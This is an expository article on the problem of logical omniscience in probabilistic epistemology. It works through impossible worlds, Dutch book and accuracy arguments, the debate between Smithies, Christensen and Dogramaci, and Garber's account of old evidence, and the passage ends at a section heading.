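# Logical omniscience and impossible worlds: whether a prior should give weight to assignments that break the logical connectives

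## How a probability over worlds makes a reasoner certain of all logic

Logical omniscience is certainty of every logical truth, together with degrees of belief that respect every logical consequence. No person has it, but the usual mathematical theory of rational belief, which represents beliefs as probabilities, implies that every reasoner does. This follows from a natural reading of probability as weight spread over possible worlds, each a complete way things might be. If the laws of logic hold at every world, then so does every logical truth, and it gets all the weight. One proposed remedy is to give some weight to impossible worlds, where some law of logic fails, so that a reasoner can begin ignorant of logic. The risk is that if worlds may break the rules for "and", "or" and "not", nothing connects one belief with another.

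The problem first became prominent in epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) credits the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka with identifying it in a 1962 book on the subject. In the standard systems of epistemic logic, someone who knows a sentence also knows whatever it implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) explains that in these systems a person knows whatever is true at every world that is possible for all they know. If X is true at all of those worlds, and Y is true wherever X is, then Y is also true at all of them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces recognition of the same difficulty for probability back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

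### Sentences, assignments and weights

Logicians build complex sentences out of simple ones with the connectives "not", "and", "or" and "if". Each connective has a truth table, a rule that determines whether the complex sentence is true or false from whether its parts are. "Not X" is true exactly when X is false. "X and Y" is true when both parts are true, and "X or Y" is true when at least one is. "If X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. A sentence without connectives is an atom.

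An assignment labels every sentence true or false, but the labels need not obey the truth tables. An assignment may label both X and "not X" true, or label "X and Y" true and X false. An assignment that obeys the truth tables for every sentence is a classical world.

A credence is a degree of belief from 0 to 1, and a reasoner's prior is its set of credences before the learning under discussion. Credences can be computed from worlds by giving each world a weight of at least 0, with the weights adding up to 1. The credence in a sentence is then the total weight of the worlds where it is true. Nilsson (1986), in *Probabilistic Logic*, defined the probability of a sentence this way for artificial intelligence programs that had to reason from uncertain rules. L sentences have at most 2 to the power L combinations of true and false. Nilsson removed the inconsistent combinations before assigning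 any weight, and this makes the reasoner logically omniscient.

### A worked example

Take three sentences, A, B and C, and suppose that C is in fact the sentence "A or B". They admit eight assignments.

| Row | A | B | C, which is "A or B" | Obeys the table for "or"? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | yes | w1 |
| 2 | true | true | false | no | w2 |
| 3 | true | false | true | yes | w3 |
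| 4 | true | false | false | no | w4 |
| 5 | false | true | true | yes | w5 |
| 6 | false | true | false | no | w6 |
| 7 | false | false | true | no | w7 |
| 8 | false | false | false | yes | w8 |

Write a, b and c for the credences in A, B and C. Adding up the rows where each sentence is true gives

a = w1 + w2 + w3 + w4
b = w1 + w2 + w5 + w6
c = w1 + w3 + w5 + w7

If rows 2, 4, 6 and 7, which break the table for "or", get no weight, then a = w1 + w3, b = w1 + w5 and c = w1 + w3 + w5. Credence in C exceeds credence in A by w5 and credence in B by w3. Since weights are never negative, c is never less than a or b. This holds even if the reasoner has not noticed that C is "A or B", because the excluded rows are exactly those where C and "A or B" differ in truth value.

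The four remaining rows determine which combinations of the three credences are possible. Solving for the weights gives w5 = c − a, w3 = c − b, w1 = a + b − c and w8 = 1 − c. All four must be at least 0, so c must be at least a, at least b, at most a + b and at most 1. Three numbers come from some weighting of the four rows exactly when they meet these conditions. Credences that are a weighted average of classical worlds are coherent, and so satisfy the axioms of probability.

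The three credences define a point in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. The eight rows are the cube's corners, and the coherent points fill the solid whose corners are the permitted rows. For A, B and "A or B", that solid is a tetrahedron with one sixth of the cube's volume. Nilsson drew the corresponding figure for P, "if P then Q" and Q, where four of the eight assignments are also consistent, and used it to find the bounds on the credence in Q. Someone with credence 0.9 in P and 0.8 in "if P then Q" must have a credence in Q between 0.7 and 0.8.

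Restoring the other four rows removes the bounds. The difference c − a becomes (w5 + w7) − (w2 + w4), which is negative whenever rows 2 and 4 together outweigh rows 5 and 7. Any three credences between 0 and 1 are now possible, so the whole cube is available. Suppose each of the eight rows has weight one eighth. Each sentence then has credence one half, and the reasoner treats A, B and "A or B" as independent. Learning that A is true removes the rows where A is false and scales up the rest so that they add to 1. C is true in half of the remaining rows, just as it was in half of the original eight, so its credence stays at one half.

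### Why every tautology gets credence 1

A tautology is a sentence that is true by the truth tables whatever truth values its atoms have. "A or not A" is one. Others are thousands of symbols long, and nobody could recognise them at sight. A classical world makes all of them true, and the proof is a short induction on the number of connectives in a sentence.

In a classical world, every sentence has the label that a person would calculate by starting from the labels on its atoms and working outwards through the truth tables. The proof is by induction on the number of connectives. A sentence with no connectives is an atom, so its label is already given. Now suppose the claim holds for every sentence with fewer than n connectives, and let S be a sentence with n. S consists of a main connective applied to one or two shorter sentences, which have their calculated labels by supposition. The world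 obeys the truth table at S, so S has its calculated label too. The claim therefore holds for every sentence. For a tautology the calculation always ends in "true", so it is labelled true in every classical world.

If all the weight lies on classical worlds, every tautology has credence 1. When "if X then Y" is a tautology, Y is true at every classical world where X is true, so credence in Y must be at least as high as credence in X. A reasoner with these credences is truth-functionally omniscient, meaning it is certain of everything that truth tables alone establish.

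Credence in a tautology T equals 1 minus the weight of the assignments that label T false. By the induction, each of those assignments breaks a truth table, either at T or at a shorter sentence inside T. A prior that gives weight only to classical worlds therefore has credence 1 in T, however it distributes that weight. A credence of 0.9 in T requires a weight of exactly 0.1 on assignments that label T false.

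Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, describes an ordinary case: a first-year student who has just learned truth tables has to determine the status of Peirce's law, "if (if (if p then q) then p), then p". The student understands "if" and what the formula means. Pettigrew argues that it is surely not irrational for the student to be less than certain of the formula when drawing up the table, and to grow more certain as each of the four rows comes out true.

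Peirce's law, "if (if (if p then q) then p) then p", contains three uses of "if". When p is true, the whole formula is true because its last part is. When p is false, "if p then q" is true, so "if (if p then q) then p" is false, and the whole formula is true because a conditional with a false first part is true. An assignment on which Peirce's law fails must break the rule for "if" at one of those three uses. So representing the student's doubt about the law as weight on worlds means giving weight to worlds that break this rule, although the student has no doubt about the rule itself. The natural reading is that such worlds stand for steps the student has yet to carry out. For longer formulas, there are soon too many steps for anyone to work through. A truth table for a formula with 100 atoms has 2^100 rows, which is more than 10^30.

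Pettigrew thinks the people who built the theory had some reason to demand omniscience. In a problem about a coin's bias, with a short list of hypotheses and twenty tosses to observe, anyone who understands the set-up can see all the logical relations, so it does no harm to assume that the reasoner sees them. One argument for the demand is that a person who violates it will accept a set of bets that together are certain to lose money.

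### What else a world may get wrong

Truth tables cover only the connectives. A world may also violate the laws for quantifiers, the words "every" and "some". For example, an assignment could label "every number is greater than 0" true and "5 is greater than 0" false. This violates the law that a claim about everything implies each of its instances, but it breaks no truth table because neither sentence contains a connective.

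Garrabrant and colleagues make the boundary precise by treating any sentence that opens with a quantifier as an atom, whatever it contains, along with simple equations and the like. They call a world propositionally consistent if the labels on its atoms determine all its other labels through the truth tables. The truth tables therefore don't apply to a statement such as "7 > 1 + 1" when it occurs only inside a quantified sentence. A propositionally consistent world is the same as a classical world as defined above, so a classical world can still be wrong about "every" and "some". Truth-functional omniscience is therefore weaker than logical omniscience, which also includes the laws of the quantifiers.

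Mistakes about the consequences of a theory are a separate case. A theory is a set of axioms and everything that follows from them, such as Peano arithmetic for the whole numbers. A world can respect every law of logic, including the laws for quantifiers, and still label "1 + 1 = 3" true, as long as it labels some axiom of arithmetic false. If it respects all of logic and labels all the axioms true, it must label every theorem true. So a mathematician who is certain of the axioms but unsure of a theorem must give weight to worlds that break some law of logic, though those worlds may break only the laws for quantifiers and still respect every connective.

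The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four definitions of an impossible world. On the widest, it is any way things could not have been, which would include the world where 1 + 1 = 3 and an axiom fails. The three narrower definitions require that a law of logic fail, that a law of classical logic fail, or that some sentence hold together with its negation. The failure of a law of logic is what matters for the question of logical ignorance. Garrabrant and colleagues go further and use "world" for any assignment, consistent or not. They admit that this usage is nonstandard but adopt it because a reasoner with limited time cannot immediately tell which assignments are inconsistent.

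### Known machines and remote digits

This matters largely because ignorance of logic is common. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein argue in *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty* (2015), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that most practical reasoning involves it. The abstract in MIRI's *New report* describes a logically uncertain reasoner as one who can reason as if they know a programming language and a program, without knowing what the program outputs.

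Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the point with a box that has one chute for a ball to enter and two for it to leave. A complicated machine inside sends the ball to one exit or the other. An observer who doesn't know which machine is in the box has what Soares and Fallenstein call environmental uncertainty. Probability theory handles this well, because the observer can divide the weight among worlds with different machines in the box. An observer has logical uncertainty if they know exactly which machine it is and understand every part, but haven't had time to work out where the ball will come out. Given the machine, its starting state and the rules that govern it, every classical world sends the ball to the same exit, because classical worlds respect the consequences of those facts. An observer who gives weight only to classical worlds therefore has credence 1 in that exit. To be unsure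 of the exit, the observer must also give weight to a world in which the same machine does something it cannot do.

Garrabrant and colleagues tell a similar story about a computer with an input wire and an output wire, and add a test for distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty. Thinking cannot reveal the output if the input depends on an unseen coin toss, but thinking is enough if the computer is working out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd. In practice the two kinds occur together. The Alignment Forum's entry on *Logical Uncertainty* points out that even a reasoner whose only question is which machine is in the box has to use logic, because judging how well an observation fits a hypothesis requires knowing what the hypothesis implies.

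Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then arithmetic implies that it is, and so does "1 + 1 = 2" when arithmetic is taken as given. Credence in a sentence may never be lower than credence in something that implies it, so a perfectly coherent reasoner who respects arithmetic must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

The statistician Leonard Savage posed this problem in terms of money in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). He observed that a person who must risk money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Suppose a ticket pays $10 if the digit is a 7. Most people who can't calculate the digit would value the ticket at about $1, since there are ten digits and no reason to favour any of them. The theory instead requires them to value it at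 $10 if the digit is a 7 and at nothing if it isn't. Savage asked whether the theory could be improved to allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would "entail paradox".

The repair is awkward because it gives a logically omniscient reasoner no reason to calculate. To decide whether a calculation is worth the effort, a person has to compare how the bet looks now with how it would look afterwards. A logically omniscient reasoner already has the answer, so the calculation has no value. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who took up Savage's problem, called it entirely general, meaning that it arises for every logical consequence and not only for the digit of pi.

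Anyone who hopes to address the problem by adding impossible worlds faces two questions, which Soares and Fallenstein state in their report. What exactly are logically impossible possibilities? And given some way of reasoning about them, what prior over them is reasonable? The digit of pi gives an example of an impossible possibility. A person who does not know the digit can consider both that it is a 7 and that it is not, though one of these is impossible.

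In the table for A, B and C, choosing the possibilities means choosing which rows to admit, and choosing a prior means choosing their weights. The choice of rows does not settle the weights. For example, a reasoner could admit all eight rows, giving 0.24 to each row that obeys "or" and 0.01 to each row that breaks it. Its credence would then be 0.50 in A and 0.73 in C. On learning A, it would raise its credence in C to 0.96, close to the certainty that logic would require. The reasoner with equal weights admits the same eight rows, but its credence in C stays at 0.50 when it learns A.

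## The view that every world must obey logic

The traditional view is that only classical worlds count, so a student who doubts Peirce's law is not fully rational, however forgivable the doubt. The main support for this view comes from dominance arguments, which fault a person's credences by showing that an alternative does better at every world under consideration. Doing better can mean having more money or being more accurate, and the mathematics is nearly the same in both cases.

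### A bet that loses at every classical world

The betting argument starts from a rule that links credences to prices. As Pettigrew gives it, a person with credence p in X should pay any amount below p dollars for a bet that pays $1 if X is true and nothing otherwise. By the same reasoning, she should sell such a bet for any amount above p dollars, and she regards exactly p dollars as a fair price. So a woman with credence 0.6 in A and 0.5 in "A or B" buys a $1 bet on A for $0.60 and sells a $1 bet on "A or B" for $0.50.

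| A | B | "A or B" | Gain on A | Gain on "A or B" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | +$0.40 | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| true | false | true | +$0.40 | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| false | true | true | −$0.60 | −$0.50 | −$1.10 |
| false | false | false | −$0.60 | +$0.50 | −$0.10 |

She loses at least ten cents at every classical world, so she would have done better to refuse both bets. Even if she buys at $0.59 and sells at $0.51, prices that strictly favour her according to her own credences, she loses at least eight cents. The bookmaker needs to know only her two credences and the truth table for "or".

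But at an assignment where A is true and "A or B" is false, she wins the bet on A, pays out nothing on "A or B", and ends up $0.90 ahead. The loss is certain only if W, the set of worlds under consideration, excludes such assignments.

Bruno de Finetti proved the general result, which Pettigrew states for any choice of W. Credences avoid a sure loss over W exactly when they are a weighted average of the assignments in W, with the same weights used for every credence.

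The proof is short for a finite list of sentences. Let c(X) be the credence in X, and let v(X) be 1 if X is true at a world and 0 if it is false there. A bet on X with stake S, at the fair price, gains S × (v(X) − c(X)) at that world, and a negative stake represents a sale. If c is a weighted average of the assignments in W, then the weighted average of v(X) is c(X), so the weighted average gain is zero for every bet and for any collection of bets. Numbers whose weighted average is zero cannot all be negative, so no collection loses at every world.

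If c is not such an average, it lies outside the solid whose corners are the assignments in W, and a flat surface separates it from the solid. The equation of that surface has one coefficient for each sentence, and these coefficients are the stakes of a losing set of bets. In the worked bet, the stakes are +1 on A and −1 on "A or B". Multiplying the credences by the stakes and adding gives 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Replacing the credences with the truth values in a classical world gives 0 or −1, because A is never true there without "A or B". The woman loses the difference, which is $0.10 or $1.10.

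When W contains exactly the classical worlds, the coherent credences are exactly those that avoid a sure loss, so the argument implies that truth-functional omniscience is required. A defender of full logical omniscience can restrict W to the worlds that also obey the laws for "every" and "some", and the theorem still applies.

### The same argument with accuracy in place of money

Many philosophers distrust arguments from betting because a person can decline to bet. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce introduced an argument based on accuracy instead of money. It requires a penalty for each credence that depends on how far the credence is from the truth. One such penalty is the squared error, which is (1 − x)² for credence x in a true sentence and x² for credence x in a false one.

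Pettigrew requires a legitimate penalty to change continuously with the credence and to be strictly proper, which means that someone with credence p expects p to receive the smallest penalty. Squared error meets both conditions. Plain distance from the truth is not strictly proper, because someone with credence 0.6 would expect a penalty of 0.6 − 0.2x from adopting credence x, and so would expect the smallest penalty from adopting credence 1. The total inaccuracy is the sum of the penalties over all sentences. Joel Predd and colleagues proved in 2009 that, for any measure of this kind, some alternative is more accurate at every world in W exactly when the original credences are not a weighted average of the assignments in W.

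The woman can improve her accuracy at every classical world by moving both credences to 0.55.

| A | "A or B" | Squared error at 0.6 and 0.5 | Squared error at 0.55 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.41 | 0.405 |
| false | true | 0.61 | 0.505 |
| false | false | 0.61 | 0.605 |

In the excluded case, where A is true and "A or B" is false, the move would raise her error from 0.41 to 0.505.

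Neither theorem determines what belongs in W. A defender of classical worlds can point out that the excluded assignments describe nothing that could happen, so nobody will ever collect the $0.90. But no bet ever pays out in any world except the actual one. If W contained only the actual world, both theorems would make any credence other than 1 in truths and 0 in falsehoods irrational. Pettigrew rejects this extreme choice because a rational person can choose something that turns out badly. Anyone who excludes worlds that break logic but keeps worlds that get the facts wrong therefore has to explain why logical error is irrational when factual error is not.

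### Why logic and not fact

Richard Foley argued in 1993 that if logical omniscience is an ideal because people can approach it more or less closely, then so is omniscience about everything else, and nobody thinks that rationality requires that. Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, responds by defending the asymmetry thesis, which holds that rationality requires omniscience and infallibility in logic but not in empirical matters.

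Smithies begins by imagining a demon who gives someone false sensory experiences. The demon can cause her to form many false beliefs without making her less rational, since she is responding sensibly to the evidence she has. But if the demon makes contradictions seem true to her, or makes "X and Y" seem false when X and Y are both true, Smithies thinks it has damaged her rationality. Smithies grants that some philosophers judge these cases differently and that intuition alone may not settle the matter.

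His more principled argument comes from a 2004 book by the philosopher David Christensen. In Christensen's example, Kelly has noticed a grizzly bear cub close by and knows that such cubs put anyone nearby in danger, but she fails to connect the two facts. Cherry also knows that bear cubs mean danger, but doesn't know that Kelly is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, yet only Kelly has reasoned badly. Christensen argues that removing every mistake like Kelly's leads, in the limit, to logical omniscience, but Cherry still wouldn't know where Kelly is.

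In *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Dogramaci (2018) explains why this reasoning leads to a requirement of logical omniscience, though he rejects the reasoning. Many people find it obvious that a rational person must accept whatever follows from her beliefs by one simple step, such as inferring Y from X and "if X then Y". Logicians have proof systems that use only simple steps but can derive every consequence in first-order logic, the logic of the connectives together with "every" and "some". So if missing any simple step is a lapse, only a logically omniscient person has no lapses.

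According to Smithies, the asymmetry arises because experience, which can mislead, justifies beliefs about the world, while the logical facts themselves justify beliefs about logic. Everyone therefore has conclusive justification for every logical truth, whether or not they have seen a proof. A proof lets a person use that justification. He thinks similar considerations apply to arithmetic and other truths people can know without experience. If he is right, W should exclude worlds that break a law of arithmetic as well as those that break a law of logic.

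### An ideal nobody reaches

No human could meet a requirement to be logically omniscient. Some logical truths are too long for anyone to read, and no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is a logical truth. Nor can any program compute credences that respect every consequence of the axioms of arithmetic. If people are obliged to do only what they can, they are not obliged to be logically omniscient.

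Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, replies that judgements of rationality do not depend on ability. Someone who calls a paranoid schizophrenic irrational does not imply that the patient could do better. People also judge one another on scales whose top no human can reach, such as freedom from wishful thinking. No car can be perfectly efficient, but a more efficient car is still better, other things being equal. Christensen proposes that coherence is the top of a similar scale, and that philosophers can study the scale by imagining a perfectly coherent reasoner.

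Smithies distinguishes an "ought" that sets a standard from one that supports praise and blame. He borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman, in which jugglers ought to keep the balls in the air whether or not they can. In his view, people ought to be logically omniscient in the first sense, but nobody deserves blame for falling short.

This defence needs a measure of how far short a person falls, and the betting argument provides one. The woman was sure to lose $0.10 on two $1 bets. Doubling the bets would double the loss, so a sensible measure divides the loss by the total amount staked, which here gives five cents per dollar. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) propose using such a measure, their "rate of incoherence" from 1999, as a guide for personal uncertainty about logic and mathematics. They present it as a reply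 to Savage, and they read his challenge as asking how to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn from thinking alone.

Incoherence can also be measured by distance. The nearest coherent pair to 0.6 and 0.5 is 0.55 and 0.55, about 0.07 away. The philosopher Julia Staffel has argued that a good measure should capture the incoherence of all of a person's credences taken together, and has defended one measure based on betting losses and a corresponding one based on distance.

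Smithies argues that having credences closer to the right ones does not always make a person closer to ideally rational. A person might be given a list of 50 theorems and 50 negations of theorems, all so complicated that the person can do no better than chance at telling them apart. The reasonable credence in each is 0.5. A guesser who happens to give 0.9 to every theorem and 0.1 to every negation is five times closer to the only coherent credences, which are 1 and 0, but has no basis for those guesses. Smithies therefore measures progress towards the ideal by the quality of the reasoning behind a credence. That fits the example better, but it means that measures of incoherence are not enough to track this progress, because they depend only on the credences, and a lucky guess can produce the same credences as a proof.

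### Whether a perfectly rational person would calculate everything

Dogramaci is not persuaded by the accuracy argument. He argues that an attitude can be provably accurate without being rational. Believing Fermat's last theorem was always guaranteed to be accurate, but it was not rational for someone who knew of no proof. He expects defenders to reply that the argument concerns ideal rationality, and he distinguishes two possible meanings of "ideal".

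Calling logical omniscience an idealization could mean that the theory leaves out real constraints for convenience, as a physics problem leaves out friction. This makes the theory easier to work with but gives no reason to believe its strange consequences. Smithies agrees, and he intends his thesis that rationality requires logical omniscience as a true claim about how people ought to reason.

"Ideally rational" could instead describe someone who obeys every norm of rationality. Dogramaci sees no reason to think that such a person would have unlimited memory, time or computing power. "Calculate faster!" is advice for becoming an ideally fast calculator. No norm of rationality requires anyone to work through every possible proof, just as none requires anyone to count the jellybeans in every jar.

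Dogramaci explains Kelly's mistake without appealing to omniscience, using the philosopher Gilbert Harman's principle that people should avoid cluttering their minds with pointless consequences of their beliefs. They must accept a consequence only if they are interested in it, or ought to be, and it either follows in one simple step or is something they recognise as following. Kelly ought to be interested in whether she is in danger, and the inference takes one step. Dogramaci also rejects Christensen's comparison with ideal chess, which is likewise beyond any human player, because a chess player has to move on every turn, while a believer may form no opinion at all.

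He disagrees with Smithies and argues that having justification for a belief permits a person to hold it but does not oblige them to. Smithies adopts the stronger working assumption that rationality requires a person to believe whatever they have sufficient justification to believe.

Christensen notes that defenders can answer the point about clutter by restricting the requirement to logical infallibility, which means being certain of every logical truth about which one has an opinion. The dominance arguments require only this, since they apply only to credences a person already has. The woman's loss came from holding two credences that clash, and she could have avoided it by having no opinion about "A or B". But the restriction does not help with a mathematician who cares about a difficult conjecture and gives it credence 0.5. If the conjecture follows logically from axioms she is certain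 of, her credence is irrational on the traditional view, while on Dogramaci's view she may keep it until she finds a proof. Dogramaci admits that he has no further argument for his claim about what rationality covers and is relying on the reader's grasp of the concept. Each side therefore relies on a premise that the other has no particular reason to accept.

Pettigrew defends a more limited version of the asymmetry. I. J. Good proved that information that takes no resources to acquire never lowers the expected value of a later decision and can raise it. Logical information meets this condition for an agent with unlimited computation and storage, so Pettigrew concludes that such an agent must acquire all of it. Observing the world still takes other resources, so the agent need not learn every empirical fact. This version avoids Dogramaci's objection because the agent is unlimited by stipulation,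 but for the same reason its conclusion doesn't apply to people, who need time to think.

### The reasoner who doubts her own proof

Christensen found a different problem with his own position. Suppose he has proved a theorem T and checked the proof several times. He knows he sometimes makes mistakes with his chequebook, so it would be foolish to bet his house against a nickel that the proof is correct. For a $300,000 house, the bet is worth taking only if the chance of a mistake is below about one in six million.

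Let M be the claim that Christensen has come to believe a falsehood, T, because of a cognitive mistake. M implies that T is false, so his credence in "not T" must be at least as high as his credence in M. If M deserves any credence, then T deserves less than 1. But T is a logical truth, so coherence requires him to give it credence 1. He may be able to do so, but it would apparently make him less rational.

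He considers the reply that the proof of T also proves M false, so he can dismiss M with certainty. Against this, he imagines learning that his friend Jocko has been slipping a drug into people's coffee, and that his own palms were sweaty while he worked. The drug causes reasoning errors in 99% of those who drink it, and most of them notice only sweaty palms. It would be absurd to dismiss this evidence by pointing to the proof, but if the reply works in the ordinary case, it works here too.

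An ideal reasoner never makes mistakes, but Christensen argues that she need not be certain of that. A spotless record does not rule out a first error today, and she may be impaired without being able to notice it. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel had argued that a bookmaker could exploit such doubts by getting a coherent agent to agree to pay a small sum if she is coherent and receive a larger one if she is not. Christensen answers that logic does not guarantee this loss, because the bookmaker profits only by knowing that she is coherent, which could have been otherwise.

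She also cannot become certain of her own ability by proving theorems. If she could be certain of 10,000 theorems in turn, and certain each time that she had made no mistake, she would seem to have excellent evidence that her reasoning is reliable. Christensen compares this to testing a fuel gauge against fuel levels read from the same gauge and finding that they always agree.

Christensen concludes that three ideals conflict: an agent's beliefs should respect logic, they should fit her evidence, and her confidence in a conclusion should reflect how reliable she takes her reasoning to be. An agent with limited evidence about herself has to violate at least one of them. He still counts coherence as an ideal, just as simplicity remains a virtue of scientific theories even when it has to give way to the data. A coherent agent can also still serve as a model of how logic constrains belief if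 the modeller sets self-doubt aside. But such a model cannot represent how Jocko's drug should affect confidence in T. If T is true at every world with positive weight, removing worlds and scaling up the rest leaves the agent's credence in T at 1, whatever the evidence.

Smithies replies that the conflict affects only imperfect agents. Evidence of the drug does not change a person's justification for T, but it prevents her from using that justification, because she would have reasoned the same way about a falsehood. She should therefore lower her confidence and refuse to bet her house. He compares her to a squash player who has just lost badly. Ideally the player would shake his opponent's hand, but he is so angry that he might hit him with his racquet, so he should leave the court. An ideal agent responds perfectly to the logical facts, so nothing prevents her from remaining certain of T,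 even if she thinks her own reasoning was probably faulty.

In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, Skipper objects that this agent must consider herself extremely lucky. If the same thing happens with a long series of theorems, she has to believe that one flawed proof after another has led her to a truth. Skipper admits that not everyone will share this intuition. He also objects to Christensen that a conflict between ideals does not settle which one the agent should give up, although in the drug case it seems clear that she should give up certainty about T. Skipper thinks that if Christensen added that the agent should give up the logical ideal, his view would differ little from denying that ideal rationality requires logical omniscience. Skipper tentatively suggests that logic restricts which reasoning steps a person may take but places no substantial limits on which credences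 she may hold.

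## The view that worlds must obey the connectives but may be wrong about what can be proved

A reasoner can be certain of every tautology and still not know what a scientific theory predicts. One compromise therefore requires worlds to obey the truth tables, which preserves truth-functional omniscience, but allows them to be wrong about what follows by any richer reasoning. Garber proposed the best-known version in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) while trying to solve a problem about scientific evidence.

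### Evidence older than the theory

In 1915 Einstein argued for his new theory of gravitation by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The point at which the planet comes closest to the sun creeps forward faster than older theory allowed, and astronomers had known this for more than half a century. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayesian theory, which represents beliefs as probabilities, seems to have no room for Einstein's argument. On the Bayesian account, evidence E supports a hypothesis H when credence in H given E is higher than credence in H alone. The first of these is

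P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E)

If E is already certain, then P(E) and P(E given H) are both 1, so by Bayes' theorem P(H given E) is just P(H). On this account old evidence cannot support a new theory, yet Copernicus relied on observations made over millennia, and Newton on laws of planetary motion that Kepler had already established.

Garber finds two problems here. The first is why Mercury's orbit still counts as good evidence for someone who has long accepted Einstein's theory. He is willing to answer this by asking how much the evidence would have raised the person's credence if they hadn't already known it. The second is how Einstein's own confidence could have risen in 1915, which can't be explained by what would have happened in other circumstances because the rise actually happened.

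Garber argues that Einstein did learn something new, which was that the theory yields the orbit. He contrasts this with a scientist who builds a theory to fit E, knowing from the start that it will. E then adds nothing later, because the scientist's initial credence in the theory already reflects the fit. The puzzle arises only when the scientist discovers the fit afterwards, which a logically omniscient scientist could never do. Assuming omniscience is harmless in a problem about a coin's bias, but in Einstein's case it leaves out what he discovered.

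Garber also rejects the asymmetry between logic and fact that Smithies later defended. He thinks someone who doesn't know the least prime number above one million is no more irrational than someone who doesn't know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

### A new sentence for "H entails E"

I. J. Good suggested letting probabilities "evolve" when someone learns that H entails E. She raises her credence in E given H to 1 and then restores coherence as best she can. Garber objects, first, that this rule doesn't determine her new credences. If she had credence 0.4 in H and 0.3 in "H and E", she could lower the first to 0.3, raise the second to 0.4, or raise both to 0.6. Second, the rule treats logical learning differently from factual learning. Third, it is useless in cases like Einstein's, where E is already certain, because credence in E given H is then already 1 and the rule recommends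 no change.

Garber prefers conditionalization, the usual rule for learning facts. The reasoner removes the worlds that the new information rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest. To learn that H entails E this way, the reasoner needs some worlds at which "H entails E" is false, even if H does entail E.

Garber makes room for them by limiting the sentences his model covers. Some Bayesians imagine a scientific robot with credences in every sentence of an ideal language of science. Garber compares his own version to a hand-held calculator. The scientist enters only the sentences that matter for the problem at hand, and the calculator treats each as an atom, whatever structure it may have in a richer language. For Mercury the atoms would be H, E and "H entails E". The scientist uses her understanding of all three to choose her credences, but the calculator works only with their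 truth values.

Garber then counts all eight assignments to these atoms as possible states of the world. Coherence still requires certainty about "H or not H", but it places no limit on the credence in "H entails E", because the set of worlds W in the betting argument now includes some where that sentence is false. Nobody can construct bets on it that lose at every world in W.

So far the third atom could mean anything, so Garber ties it to the other two with a condition based on modus ponens, the rule that lets a person infer E from H and "H entails E". The condition is

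P(H and E and "H entails E") = P(H and "H entails E")

This gives weight 0 to any world where H and "H entails E" are true and E is false. For the three atoms, it removes one of the eight rows. The consequences are sensible. Someone certain of "H entails E" must be certain of "if H then E". If H entails E and E turns out to be false, H must be false too. If a hypothesis entails two sentences that contradict each other by the truth tables, it gets credence 0.

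Garber proves that this condition doesn't bring omniscience back, even when it applies to many sentences. He starts with a language that has infinitely many atoms and adds a new atom "A entails B" for every pair of sentences A and B in it. Some coherent credences satisfy the condition everywhere and still give every new atom a value strictly between 0 and 1, except that "A entails B" gets 0 when A is a tautology and B is a contradiction.

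The proof gives each new atom the same truth value as some sentence of the old language. It starts with credences that assign 0 only to contradictions and has four cases.

- If A is neither a tautology nor a contradiction, let "A entails B" be true exactly when "not A" is. A and "A entails B" are then never true together, so no world breaks the condition.
- If A is a contradiction, any old atom will do, because A is never true.
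- If A is a tautology and B is not, use B itself.
- If both are tautologies, any old atom will do again, because B is never false.

Every one of these stand-ins has a credence strictly between 0 and 1, except when B is a contradiction in the third case.

The proof shows that the condition is consistent with logical ignorance, but it also shows that the condition is weak. In the first case, "H entails E" has the same truth value as "not H", whatever E is about. Garber notes that the condition would also hold if "H entails E" meant "H and E". The condition also does not imply that if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. He accepts that such rules could be added, but warns that each one leaves less freedom and brings logical omniscience closer.

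### What happens when the scientist learns the entailment

Garber gives a numerical example in which E is certain from the start. The four rows where E is false have no weight, which leaves these:

| H | "H entails E" | Weight before | Weight after learning "H entails E" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| false | true | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| true | false | 0.1 | 0 |
| false | false | 0.5 | 0 |

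The scientist's credence in H starts at 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. When she learns that H entails E, she removes the last two rows and divides the others by 0.4, which raises her credence in H to 0.75. She is certain of E throughout. Garber proves that such priors exist for any starting credences in H and "H entails E" strictly between 0 and 1, except in a few special cases where the truth tables already connect H and E.

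Learning that H entails E raises credence in H exactly when the scientist thinks H more likely to entail E if H is true than if it is false. In the table those two probabilities are 0.75 and about 0.17. If the four weights were 0.06, 0.34, 0.34 and 0.26 instead, H and "H entails E" would each still start at 0.4, but the same discovery would lower credence in H to 0.15. Garber admits that he could find no illuminating account of when a reasonable person should have a prior on which the discovery raises credence in H. He wouldn't expect such a prior where H is an arbitrary hypothesis in biology and E is Kepler's laws.

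The modus ponens condition does not help here. The only row it forbids has E false, and once E is certain that row already has zero weight. So in the cases Garber set out to explain, no formal constraint connects the atom "H entails E" with H and E, and the scientist's choice of prior produces the whole effect.

### Whether the new sentence means entailment

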